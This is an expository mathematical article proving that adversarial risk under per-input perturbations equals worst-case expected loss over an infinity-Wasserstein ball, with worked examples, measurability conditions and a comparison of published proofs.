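# Adversarial Risk and Worst-Case Risk over an Infinity-Wasserstein Ball: Their Equivalence and Its Limits

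## Perturbed inputs, perturbed distributions and the Wasserstein distance

Adversarial risk is a machine-learning model's expected loss when an attacker moves every input to the worst point within a fixed distance of it. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) addresses the possibility that the data come from a different distribution than the designer assumed. It uses the largest expected loss over a set of distributions. The two quantities are equal when that set is a ball in the infinity-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Researchers use this equality to apply results about distributions to adversarial training, a common defence against tampered inputs.

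### Loss, adversarial examples and adversarial risk

A supervised model learns from pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as an image, and y is its label, such as "cat". The loss ℓ(x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output for x gets worse. The simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 when the model picks the wrong label and 0 otherwise. Training normally uses a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The notation ℓ(x, y) omits the model's parameters, which stay fixed while the attacker acts.

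The pairs come from a probability distribution P, called the nominal distribution, and the expected loss E_P[ℓ(x, y)] is the average loss over P. Nobody knows the true distribution of images, so training minimises the average loss over a sample of n pairs. That average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each pair in the sample.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues for looking beyond expected loss because a model with low expected risk may still do arbitrarily poorly on any single input. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately sought out because the model does poorly on them. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) describes them as seemingly imperceptible changes to the data that make a neural network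 misbehave, for instance by misclassifying an image.

The attacker may replace an input x with any x′ satisfying ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is a norm on inputs and ε is the attacker's budget. The set of all such x′ is the ε-ball around x. For images, the usual norms are the Euclidean norm and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The budget should be small enough that the true label stays the same throughout the ball, since otherwise the model could be counted wrong for labelling an image "dog" after the attacker has changed it from a cat into a dog.

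The adversarial risk of the model is then

R(ε) = E_{(x,y)∼P} [ max_{‖x′−x‖≤ε} ℓ(x′, y) ].

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker sees each pair (x, y) and picks the worst x′ in the ball for that pair. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because the loss may approach its worst value in the ball without reaching it.) The budget of ε applies to each input separately, so any part left unused on one input cannot be used on another. Staib and Jegelka (2017) call this attacker a pointwise adversary in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*.

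For example, suppose a model labels numbers below zero "negative" and numbers above zero "positive". The sample has two negative points, −2 and −0.3, and two positive points, 0.4 and 1.5. The model classifies all four correctly, so its expected 0-1 loss is zero. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can push −0.3 and 0.4 across the threshold but not the other two, so R(0.5) = 2/4. Moving the threshold to 0.25 would protect −0.3 but not 0.4. No classifier can protect both, because their ε-balls overlap and any label the model gives in the overlap is wrong for one of them. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, state that zero adversarial risk with two classes is possible only if a gap of at least 2ε separates them.

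Adversarial training minimises the adversarial risk of the training sample over the model's parameters. It alternates between finding bad perturbations for the current model and adjusting the model to do better on them. According to Staib and Jegelka, programmers search for the worst perturbation only approximately, with either one step along a linear approximation of the loss (the fast gradient sign method) or several such steps. Sinha and colleagues show that finding it exactly is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. An approximate search cannot exceed the true maximum, so the loss measured during training is a lower bound on the sample's adversarial risk.

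### Worst cases over distributions

DRO puts the maximum in a different place. The designer chooses a set of distributions and then looks for the model that minimises

max_{Q in the set} E_{(x,y)∼Q} [ ℓ(x, y) ].

Here the attacker is a distributional adversary, who replaces P once with another distribution Q from the set. The model then faces ordinary draws from Q. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's set contains every demand distribution with that mean and variance. More recent work mostly uses a ball of all distributions within some distance of a nominal one. The designer can shrink the ball as more data increase confidence in the nominal distribution.

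Suppose we slightly alter every photograph in a dataset. The new dataset looks the same to a person, but the two have no photograph in common. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points, so it is infinite between these datasets even though each new photograph is close to an old one. Sinha and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring Wasserstein distances, whose balls include distributions with different support (roughly, the set of points that can occur).

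### Couplings and the Wasserstein distances

The Wasserstein distances grew out of a problem about moving earth that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of two random points, z and z′, in which z on its own follows P and z′ on its own follows Q. Kuhn and colleagues interpret a coupling as a transportation plan. If P and Q are two piles of sand of equal weight, the coupling fixes what share of the sand at each place z in the first pile goes to each place z′ in the second. A plan may split the sand from one place among several destinations. Usually many plans turn P into Q, and some move sand farther than necessary.

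With d(z, z′) for the distance between two points, the p-Wasserstein distance, for p ≥ 1, is

W_p(P, Q) = min over couplings of ( E[ d(z, z′)^p ] )^{1/p}.

For p = 1 this is the average distance that the sand travels under the best plan. Larger values of p make long journeys count for more. The infinity-Wasserstein distance drops averages altogether:

W_∞(P, Q) = min over couplings of ( the smallest cap c such that d(z, z′) ≤ c with probability one ).

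As Pydi and Jog put it, W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε exactly when some coupling carries P to Q without moving any mass further than ε. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around P contains every Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε. The Wasserstein robust risk V_p(ε) is the largest expected loss over that ball.

The Wasserstein distance in this setting compares two distributions of images, while the norm inside d compares the pixels of two individual images. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) separate the roles of the norm and p in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*. The norm governs how flexibly the attacker can spread a change over the pixels of one image, and p governs how flexibly they can spread changes over the images.

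### Why the balls shrink as p grows

Suppose the nominal distribution puts weight 1/100 on each of 100 points that lie far apart, and one point moves by a distance of 1 while the other 99 stay where they are. The best transport plan moves only the mass at that point, since any other plan would carry mass across the long distances between points. One per cent of the mass travels a distance of 1, so W_p = (0.01 × 1^p)^{1/p} = 0.01^{1/p}. Hence W_1 = 0.01 and W_2 = 0.1. The value increases with p, and W_∞ = 1 because W_∞ is the largest distance that any mass travels under the best plan. Now suppose instead that all 100 points move by 0.1.

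| Change to the sample | W_1 | W_2 | W_10 | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point in 100 moves by 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Every point moves by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both new distributions lie on the edge of the W_2 ball of radius 0.1, but only the one in the second row belongs to the W_∞ ball of that radius. Concentrating the movement on a single point increases W_∞ much more than W_2, because W_∞ depends on the largest distance moved, while W_2 averages the squared distances.

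If p is smaller than q, then W_p(P, Q) never exceeds W_q(P, Q). For any coupling, Jensen's inequality implies that the p-th-power average of the distances moved is at most the q-th-power average. This holds in particular for the coupling that is optimal for W_q. Since W_p minimizes the p-th-power average over all couplings, it is no larger than W_q. The cap in W_∞ is at least as large as each of these averages, so W_p never exceeds W_∞ either. Kuhn and colleagues also prove, following a 1984 result of Givens and Shortt, that W_p rises to W_∞ as p goes to infinity, which is the reason for the name.

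A smaller distance makes for a larger ball. Any Q within W_q distance ε of P is also within W_p distance ε, and so for equal radius the W_1 ball contains the W_2 ball, and every one of them contains the W_∞ ball. A maximum over a larger set is at least as large, which gives

V_∞(ε) ≤ V_q(ε) ≤ V_p(ε) ≤ V_1(ε) for 1 ≤ p ≤ q.

So at a fixed radius, the distributional adversary is weakest at p = ∞. Pydi and Jog (2019) note the same nesting of adversaries in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

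### Keeping the labels fixed

The data are pairs, so d has to measure the distance between (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and the natural worry is that a distributional adversary would simply swap labels. If turning a "cat" label into a "dog" label cost some finite amount, an attacker with a large enough budget would do so and leave the pictures alone. The model would then suffer for being right. Bai and colleagues, like Sinha and colleagues before them, rule this out with the distance

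d((x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂)) = ‖x₁ − x₂‖ if y₁ = y₂, and ∞ if y₁ ≠ y₂.

A coupling that moves any probability from one label to another now has infinite cost, for every p. Each distribution in a ball of finite radius therefore has the same proportion of every label as P, so the adversary can change inputs but not labels. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) uses the same convention for regression, where y is a number to predict and the attacker cannot change it. Infinite costs can encode other restrictions too. Sinha and colleagues point out that an infinite cost for changes outside a small region of an image confines the attacker to that region.

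The convention leaves out label errors, so robustness over such a Wasserstein ball covers only changes to the inputs. If even one cat picture in a dataset is wrongly labeled "dog", the label counts differ from those of the correct dataset, and the two datasets are infinitely far apart.

Pydi and Jog's 2019 paper sets the budget slightly differently, requiring the input distribution of each class to stay within W_p distance ε of the original. For p = ∞ the two constraints are equivalent, since a cap on how far inputs move that holds within every class holds overall. For finite p they differ, because a single budget for the whole dataset lets the attacker perturb one class more by perturbing another less.

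### The equality

With these definitions the theorem is short:

R(ε) = V_∞(ε).

The expected loss when an attacker moves each input separately, by at most ε, equals the largest expected loss over all data distributions within infinity-Wasserstein distance ε of the original. On the left, the attacker solves a separate problem for each input. On the right, the attacker chooses a whole distribution at once and may split the mass at a point or coordinate changes across the dataset, but this extra freedom doesn't raise the expected loss as long as the cap ε applies to every bit of mass. For finite p, ε limits only an average, so the attacker can move some mass farther than ε by moving other mass less, and in general only R(ε) ≤ V_p(ε) holds. Staib and Jegelka proved both statements in 2017.

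Versions of the equality make different assumptions about the loss and the data, partly because the worst loss in a ball, as a function of the input, may not have a well-defined expectation. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. Kuhn and colleagues prove it on a closed and bounded input space, and credit a 2017 paper by Gao and co-workers with first discovering it, for discrete nominal distributions such as those given by a training sample. Stefansson and colleagues treat the equivalence as known under mild conditions and cite *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* by Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) for the general result.

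Four kinds of evidence bear on what the equality means for adversarial training. Proofs establish the equality for an ideal attacker who always finds the true maximum. For linear models, one can calculate R(ε) and V_p(ε) exactly and see how much they differ when p is finite. Such calculations are mostly impossible for neural networks, so researchers rely on experiments with approximate attacks. Statistical theory addresses data outside the training sample, which the equality does not cover because it relates two risks of the same nominal distribution.

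## Proof that the two risks are equal

The proof consists of two inequalities. Fix a model and let ℓ*(x, y) be the maximum of ℓ(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. Then R(ε) = E_P[ℓ*(x, y)]. Moving every input to a point that attains this maximum produces a distribution inside the W_∞ ball, so V_∞(ε) is at least R(ε). Conversely, every distribution in the ball arises from P by moves of length at most ε. No such move can raise the loss of a pair (x, y) above ℓ*(x, y), so V_∞(ε) is at most R(ε).

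The argument below takes for granted that the expectations exist, which requires some regularity (measurability) of the loss.

### Moving every input to its worst point

For each pair (x, y), pick a point x* in the ball around x where the loss reaches its maximum, and let T be the map that sends (x, y) to (x*, y). If we draw a pair from P and apply T, the result follows a new distribution Q*, called the push-forward of P under T. Its expected loss is

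E_{Q*}[ℓ] = E_P[ℓ(x*, y)] = E_P[ℓ*(x, y)] = R(ε).

Q* also belongs to the W_∞ ball. The joint distribution of a pair and its image under T is a coupling of P and Q*. This coupling moves no input further than ε and changes no label, so W_∞(P, Q*) ≤ ε. It follows that V_∞(ε) ≥ R(ε).

If the loss does not attain its supremum over a ball, we choose x* so that its loss is within δ of the supremum. This gives V_∞(ε) ≥ R(ε) − δ for every δ > 0, so V_∞(ε) ≥ R(ε).

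The same map also proves R(ε) ≤ V_p(ε) for every finite p. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, stop at this inequality because they wanted an upper bound on adversarial risk on unseen data, which requires only this direction. They use p = 1, which gives the largest ball and so the loosest bound. Their distance between examples with different labels is finite, so the ball also includes distributions in which some labels have changed, which loosens the bound further.

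### Why no distribution in the ball does worse

Now let Q be any distribution in the W_∞ ball, and let π be a coupling of P and Q that moves no mass further than ε. Draw (x, y) and (x′, y′) together from π. With probability one, y′ = y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so x′ is one of the points over which ℓ*(x, y) takes its maximum. Therefore ℓ(x′, y′) ≤ ℓ*(x, y), and averaging over π gives

E_Q[ℓ(x′, y′)] = E_π[ℓ(x′, y′)] ≤ E_π[ℓ*(x, y)] = E_P[ℓ*(x, y)] = R(ε).

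The first equality holds because (x′, y′) has distribution Q, and the second because (x, y) has distribution P. Since Q was arbitrary, V_∞(ε) ≤ R(ε).

The inequality ℓ(x′, y′) ≤ ℓ*(x, y) holds for every draw, before any averaging, so a distributional adversary gains nothing from its extra freedom. Suppose π splits the mass at x, sending 30% of it to x₁ and 70% to x₂. The loss from that mass is 0.3 ℓ(x₁, y) + 0.7 ℓ(x₂, y), which cannot exceed the larger of the two losses, so the attacker does at least as well by sending all of it to the point with the larger loss. Coordinating changes across the dataset does not help either, because the loss on each pair and the limit on how far its input can move do not depend on what happens to the other pairs.

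### Four points

Suppose the sample has four points with the same label, each with weight 1/4. The model classifies all of them correctly, and they lie at distances 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60 from the region where it gives the wrong label. This error region includes its boundary. The loss is the 0-1 loss and the budget is ε = 0.2.

| Distance to the error region | Worst loss within 0.2 | Distance the attacker moves the point |
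|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The second column averages 0.5, so R(0.2) = 0.5. The distribution Q* has two points at the edge of the error region and two at their original positions. It lies within W_∞ distance 0.15 of the sample and has an expected loss of 0.5, so V_∞(0.2) is at least 0.5.

No other distribution in the ball gives a higher loss. Mass from the third point always ends at least 0.10 away from the error region, and mass from the fourth at least 0.40 away. Half of the total mass therefore always stays correctly classified, so V_∞(0.2) = 0.5. If the attacker sends only half of the second point's mass into the error region, the loss falls to 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. The first point could move 0.15 farther than it needs to, which is more than the 0.10 the third point lacks, but the cap applies to each point separately, so this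 unused distance cannot be transferred. A finite-p ball allows such transfers.

For the 0-1 loss and an error region that includes its boundary, both risks equal the share of P that lies within ε of the error region. Zhang and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for chance constraints, which require an event to happen with at least a given probability. In the example, both risks are 0 for ε below 0.05, then jump to 0.25 at ε = 0.05, 0.5 at 0.15, 0.75 at 0.30 and 1 at 0.60.

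### A coupling at exactly ε

The proof that V_∞(ε) ≤ R(ε) used a coupling that moves no mass further than ε. The definition of W_∞ alone does not guarantee that such a coupling exists, because its "minimum" over couplings is, strictly speaking, an infimum, the greatest lower bound of the caps that couplings achieve. If W_∞(P, Q) = ε, the definition guarantees only that for every n there is a coupling π_n with a cap of at most ε + 1/n.

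Using π_n in the proof gives only V_∞(ε) ≤ R(ε + 1/n), which is too weak wherever R jumps. Suppose we change the four-point example so that the error region excludes its boundary. With ε = 0.30, the attacker can move the third point to the boundary but not across it, so R(0.30) = 0.5. With any larger budget below 0.60, the attacker can move it across, and the risk is 0.75. The bound from π_n therefore doesn't determine whether V_∞(0.30) is 0.5 or 0.75.

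When P and Q each put weight on finitely many points, there are only finitely many distances between a point of P and a point of Q. For large enough n, none of these distances lies in the interval (ε, ε + 1/n], so a coupling that moves no mass further than ε + 1/n moves none further than ε.

For general distributions, Zhang and colleagues and Pydi and Jog obtain the coupling as a limit of the π_n:

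1. For any small δ, there are compact sets K and K′ (in ordinary Euclidean space, closed and bounded sets) such that P gives K a probability above 1 − δ and Q gives K′ a probability above 1 − δ. Every π_n has the marginals P and Q, so every π_n gives the pair of sets a probability above 1 − 2δ. The same two sets work for all n, so no mass drifts off to infinity as n grows.
2. Under this condition, called tightness, Prokhorov's theorem provides a subsequence of the π_n that converges weakly to some joint distribution π. Weak convergence means that the expectation of every bounded continuous function converges.
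3. Since every π_n has the marginals P and Q, so does π. It is therefore a coupling of P and Q.
4. Let g = min(1, max(d(z, z′) − ε, 0)). This function is positive exactly where mass moves too far, and its expectation under π_n is at most 1/n. It is bounded and continuous, so its expectation under π is the limit of these expectations, which is 0. A function that is never negative and has expectation 0 equals 0 with probability one, so π moves no mass further than ε.

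The distance d is infinite between points with different labels, so one applies this argument to each label separately. The argument takes a limit of couplings and does not involve the loss, so the theorem holds at radius exactly ε even if the loss is discontinuous. The existence of such a coupling was known before anyone applied it to adversarial risk. *Stability of invariant measures* (2008) proves it, also using a weakly convergent subsequence.

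Step 4 needs a continuous distance, and Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example on the unit square where the equality fails without one. The distance between two distinct points is 101 plus their horizontal gap if they are at the same height, and 100 plus their horizontal and vertical gaps otherwise. P is uniform on the left edge, and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. Each point on the left edge is 102 from the point on the right edge at the same height and more than 101 from every other point on that edge, so R(101) = 0.

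We can cut the left edge into tiny pieces and swap neighbouring pieces while crossing. Each point then changes its height by some small δ and travels 101 + δ, and the points fill the right edge uniformly. Since δ can be made arbitrarily small, the uniform distribution on the right edge is at W_∞ distance 101 from P, so V_∞(101) = 1. As the swaps become finer, the couplings approach the one that keeps every height fixed, which moves every point a distance of 102. A distance induced by a norm is continuous, so this cannot happen in the usual setting of adversarial training.

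The limit is unnecessary if the ball contains only distributions with W_∞(P, Q) strictly below ε, because the definition then guarantees a coupling with a cap below ε. Zhang and colleagues prove this version separately, with the attacker's moves also strictly shorter than ε. This version does not require the distance to be continuous.

### Consequences for training and for attacks

The equality holds for each model separately, and the proof makes no assumption about how the loss depends on the model's parameters. R(ε) and V_∞(ε) are therefore the same function of the parameters, whether the model is linear or a deep network. They have the same minimisers and minimum, and a model within 0.01 of the minimum for one is within 0.01 for the other.

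The equality also holds for every nominal distribution P, including the empirical distribution and the true distribution. Minimising the adversarial risk on the training sample is therefore the same problem as DRO over a W_∞ ball around the empirical distribution, and the two risks are equal on the whole population.

It follows, too, that randomising does not help the attacker against a fixed model. A randomised attack assigns to each pair (x, y) a probability distribution over points in the ball around x and draws x′ from it. A deterministic attack is a special case, and every randomised attack produces some distribution in the W_∞ ball. This gives the chain

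best deterministic attack ≤ best randomised attack ≤ V_∞(ε) = R(ε).

The map T is a deterministic attack with expected loss R(ε), so all the terms are equal. Pydi and Jog proved in 2022 that a deterministic attack reaches this value when the loss is upper semicontinuous in x, meaning that the loss at a point is never below the limit of the losses at points approaching it. The 0-1 loss satisfies this condition when the error region includes its boundary. An exact value of R(ε) for a model therefore also applies to attackers who randomise or plan their changes across the whole dataset. Minimax theorems address the separate question of whether the model can gain by randomising.

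The two adversaries cause the same loss but choose x′ differently. In Pydi and Jog's 2019 account, the pointwise adversary sees x and chooses x′ based on it, while the distributional adversary fixes a distribution for each label and then draws x′ without regard to x. The expected loss depends only on the distribution of (x′, y), so it is the same for both procedures when they produce the same distribution.

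The equality is an identity between two objectives and does not make any model more robust. The model in the four-point example errs on half of the points under either description. The term "distributionally robust" also does not imply protection against larger changes, since V_∞(ε) does not bound the loss outside the W_∞ ball.

Writing the risk as a maximum over distributions does not make it easier to compute, because finding the worst distribution in the ball still means finding the worst point for each input. An approximate attack that underestimates R(ε) underestimates V_∞(ε) by the same amount.

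### Who proved it, and under what assumptions

Staib and Jegelka stated the equality in 2017 as the p = ∞ case of a proposition mainly about the inequality R(ε) ≤ V_p(ε), which they proved with the map T to show that DRO generalises adversarial training. For the reverse direction at p = ∞, they say only that no point may move more than ε anyway and that "there is no reason to split mass". The remark about splitting is correct, but they do not show that a coupling exists in which no point moves more than ε. In using T, they also implicitly assume, as Tu and colleagues do, that a measurable map attains the maximum for every input. Pydi and Jog pointed out this assumption in 2019 and noted that such a map does not always exist.

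Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh give a proof of both directions in an appendix to *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation*. They assume that the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values, which ensures that each closed ball contains a worst point. For the reverse direction, they take couplings with caps ε + 1/k and consider the random perturbations w_k = x′_k − x_k, which all lie in one bounded ball. They claim that a subsequence of the w_k converges almost surely. This holds for a bounded sequence of fixed vectors but can fail for random ones. For example, a sequence of independent coin flips is bounded, but any subsequence chosen in advance almost surely fails to converge. Compactness does guarantee weak convergence, which is enough by the four-step argument above. The lemma is therefore correct, although its published proof has a gap.

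Pydi and Jog (2019) give a complete proof of a slightly different statement. They define the pointwise adversary's risk as the highest expected loss of any randomised attack, instead of the expected maximum loss over each ball, so they don't need to show that worst points exist. To turn a distribution in the ball into an attack, they take the limiting coupling π and move each x according to π's conditional distribution given x. This is a randomised attack within the budget. They therefore prove that the highest expected loss of any randomised attack equals V_∞(ε), but not that this value equals the expected maximum. Pydi and Jog proved this second equality in 2022 for a very broad class of losses.

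Zhang and colleagues reached the same formula from operations research as a duality theorem, which turns a maximum over infinitely many distributions into something one can calculate. For finite p, the dual problem includes a multiplier on the transport cost, which one has to optimise. For p = ∞ there is no multiplier, and the dual is the adversarial risk itself. Their theorem covers any measurable loss whose expectation under P is not minus infinity, and any continuous transport cost in place of the distance.

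| Work | What it equates | Condition on the loss | Space of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staib and Jegelka, 2017, Proposition 3.1 | R(ε) and V_∞(ε) | None stated; the proof needs a measurable choice of worst points | A metric space |
| Khim and Loh, 2018, Lemma 22 | R(ε) and V_∞(ε) | Continuous, or finitely many values | Euclidean space with an ℓ_p norm |
| Pydi and Jog, 2019, Theorem 1 | Best randomised attack and V_∞(ε) | Measurable and non-negative | A separable Hilbert space |
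| Pydi and Jog, 2022, Theorem 4 | R(ε) and V_∞(ε); with an upper semicontinuous loss, also the best deterministic and randomised attacks | Upper semi-analytic (a class that includes all Borel-measurable losses) | A complete separable metric space |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022, Theorem 2 | R(ε) and V_∞(ε) | Measurable, with expectation under P above minus infinity | A complete separable metric space with a continuous transport cost |

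## Conditions the proof needs

The two-step proof that R(ε) = V_∞(ε) relies on two conditions that it doesn't establish. It averages ℓ*(x, y), the largest loss in the ball around x, so this function must have an expectation. It also moves every input to a worst or nearly worst point, and the rule T that picks these points must be measurable for the result to be a probability distribution. For some losses, a careless argument fails on either condition. The continuous losses of ordinary neural networks cause no problems, and the 0-1 loss needs care only for inputs at distance exactly ε from the error region.

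### Sets without a probability

A probability distribution cannot always assign a probability to every set of points. For example, under the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, shifting a set doesn't change its probability, if points that run off the right end re-enter at the left. The interval can be split into a countably infinite number of pieces that are shifted copies of one another in this way, so the pieces would all have the same probability. Their probabilities would then add up to either zero or infinity, but they must add up to 1, so the pieces cannot be assigned probabilities. Let N be one of these pieces.

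The usual remedy is to give probabilities only to Borel sets. These are the open sets and everything one can build from them by taking complements and countable unions, over and over. Nearly every set that a person could describe explicitly is Borel. A function f is Borel if the set {f > t}, where f exceeds t, is Borel for every number t. Such sets are what an average requires, since for a loss that is never negative

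E_P[ℓ] = ∫₀^∞ P(ℓ > t) dt.

Here and below, the label is fixed, so ℓ depends only on the input. The supremum of countably many Borel functions is Borel, because it exceeds t on the union of the sets where the individual functions do. This argument doesn't apply to ℓ*, because a ball contains uncountably many points. But ℓ*(x) exceeds t exactly when some point within ε of x has a loss above t, so {ℓ* > t} is the set of all points within ε of some point in {ℓ > t}, which we call the ε-enlargement of {ℓ > t}. The adversarial risk is therefore well defined if ε-enlargements of Borel sets have probabilities.

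### Enlarging a Borel set

On the real line, the ε-enlargement of a Borel set is always Borel, because it is a union of intervals of length 2ε, and any such union is an open set plus at most countably many endpoints. This fails in three dimensions, where Pydi and Jog proved in 2022 that for every ε > 0 there is a Borel set whose ε-enlargement is not Borel. Their construction starts from the known fact that a square of side 2ε contains a Borel set S whose projection onto one side of the square is not Borel.

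1. Bend the square into half of a cylinder of radius ε, with the axis of the cylinder parallel to that side. The bent copy of S, call it A, is still a Borel set.
2. Every point of A lies at distance exactly ε from the axis, and the nearest axis point is the one at the same position lengthwise.
3. A point on the axis is therefore within ε of A exactly when its position belongs to the shadow of S.
4. If the enlargement of A were Borel, so would be the part of it on the axis. But that part is a copy of the shadow.

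The example depends on moves of length exactly ε, because the points at distance less than ε from A form a union of open balls, which is open and hence Borel.

The enlargement of a Borel set A has a well-defined probability even when it is not Borel. The pairs (x, x′) with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and x′ in A form a Borel set in the space of pairs, and the enlargement is the projection of that set onto the first coordinate. Such projections are called analytic sets. For any distribution P, an analytic set lies between a smaller and a larger Borel set that have the same probability under P, so its own probability must be that value. A set with this property for every P is called universally measurable. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) gives the projection argument in a few lines. It also corrects its first version, which had extended the claim to enlargements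 of universally measurable sets in arbitrary metric spaces. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that the extension does hold in Euclidean space.

Pydi and Jog require the loss ℓ to be upper semi-analytic, which means that {ℓ > t} is an analytic set for every t. Every Borel loss satisfies this condition. Enlarging an analytic set by the perturbation radius gives another analytic set, so ℓ* is also upper semi-analytic and its expectation exists.

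### Choosing the worst points

Suppose the loss is constant, so that every point in every ball is a worst point. Let the attacker move x to the right by ε if x belongs to the set N above, and to the left by ε otherwise. Each input stays within its ball and ends at a worst point. But the attack doesn't produce a distribution, because the probability that an input moves right would be the probability of N, which is undefined.

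Here the attacker can leave every point where it is. In general, the proof needs a guarantee that an acceptable rule exists, which measurable selection theorems provide. Pydi and Jog apply one to an upper semi-analytic loss. For every δ > 0, they obtain a universally measurable map that moves no input by more than ε and reaches a loss within δ of ℓ*(x) at each x. These maps can replace T in the proof that V_∞(ε) ≥ R(ε).

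### Four definitions of the attack

Measurability is one reason why the literature contains several definitions of adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog compare four:

- **Expected supremum.** This is R(ε), the average of the largest loss in each ball.
- **Transport maps.** The attacker picks one measurable map for each label, and the map moves inputs by at most ε. The risk is the highest expected loss over all such maps. This definition avoids averaging ℓ*.
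- **Markov kernels.** A Markov kernel is the formal term for a randomised attack. The risk is the highest expected loss over all such attacks.
- **W_∞ ball.** This is V_∞(ε), the highest expected loss over the ball.

The risk under maps is at most the risk under kernels, which is at most V_∞(ε). Pydi and Jog prove that R(ε) = V_∞(ε) for upper semi-analytic losses, and that all four quantities are equal for upper semicontinuous losses.

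All four quantities agree under a weaker condition than the one stated. Nearly optimal maps exist for every upper semi-analytic loss, so the supremum of the expected loss over maps already equals R(ε). The value over kernels lies between the two, so it equals R(ε) as well. Upper semicontinuity also guarantees a single map that attains this value exactly.

| Loss | Definitions that agree | Does the ball contain a worst distribution? |
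|---|---|---|
| Upper semi-analytic (every Borel loss, for instance) | All four | Not always |
| Upper semicontinuous | All four | Yes, and a map produces it |
| 0-1 loss with Borel error regions | All four | Yes, and a map produces it |

For the 0-1 loss, some researchers avoid the measurability problem by changing how the error region is enlarged. One variant counts an input as an error if its distance to the region is at most ε, even when no point of the region is within ε of it. If the error region is all x > 1 and ε = 1, this variant counts the input 0 as an error, although the attacker can move it only as far as 1, which is outside the region. The other variant requires the distance to be strictly less than ε. Both enlarged sets are always Borel. Pydi (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, objects that neither variant reduces to the ordinary risk at ε = 0.

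The variants differ only on inputs at distance exactly ε from the error region, and Pydi and Jog prove that in Euclidean space the set of these inputs has zero volume. Let e be such an input and let r be any radius up to ε. Some point a of the error region lies at a distance below ε + r/4 from e. Take the point at distance r/2 from e on the line towards a, and draw a ball of radius r/4 around it. Every point of this ball is less than ε from a, so the ball contains no inputs at distance exactly ε from the error region. The set therefore has gaps of a fixed relative size around each of its points at every small scale, which a set with positive volume cannot have. So all the variants give the same risk if the inputs have a probability density. A training sample has no density, and one of its inputs can lie at distance exactly ε, so the variants can give different risks on it.

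The W_∞ ball of radius ε around P cannot be enlarged without breaking the equality for some bounded continuous loss. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that for any Q outside the ball, some bounded continuous function has a higher average under Q than its adversarial average under P.

### Losses that are only Lebesgue measurable

Pydi and Jog also state the equality in Euclidean space for a wider class, the Lebesgue measurable losses. A set is Lebesgue measurable if it differs from a Borel set only inside a set of zero volume. They prove that ℓ* is then also Lebesgue measurable, and conclude that R(ε) is well defined for any distribution of the data. Pydi repeats the statement in his dissertation, but the proof supports it only when the data have a density.

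The adversarial risk R(ε) may not exist if the loss is only Lebesgue measurable. For example, let the inputs be uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in the plane, and let N be a non-measurable subset of [0, 1]. Let the loss be 1 at the points (v, ε) with v in N, and 0 everywhere else. This loss is Lebesgue measurable because the set where it is 1 has zero area. With the Euclidean norm, an attacker can move an input (t, 0) to (v, ε) only if t = v, so the attack succeeds exactly when t is in N. Since N has no probability, R(ε) doesn't exist.

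If the data distribution has a density, R(ε) exists, but the W_∞ ball still contains distributions without one, and the loss may have no expectation under some of them. The equality holds if the supremum excludes the distributions under which the loss has no expectation. For almost every x, the losses at a suitable countable set of points come arbitrarily close to ℓ*(x), and any loss has an expectation under a distribution on a countable set. This problem does not arise in the Borel case, for which Frank and Niles-Weed prove the equality in Euclidean space without assuming a density.

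### The interchangeability principle

Zhang and colleagues collect the requirements in one condition, which they call the interchangeability principle. Let φ(x, x′) be the attacker's payoff for moving x to x′. The principle holds for φ if the largest payoff at x is a function of x that one can average under P, and

E_{x∼P}[ sup_{x′} φ(x, x′) ] = sup_γ E_{(x,x′)∼γ}[ φ(x, x′) ],

where γ ranges over all joint distributions of x and x′ in which x follows P. On the left the attacker optimises separately at each x. On the right they choose one joint distribution for everything, which has to be a legitimate probability distribution. The left side is never smaller, as long as it exists, and the principle adds that joint distributions can come arbitrarily close to it.

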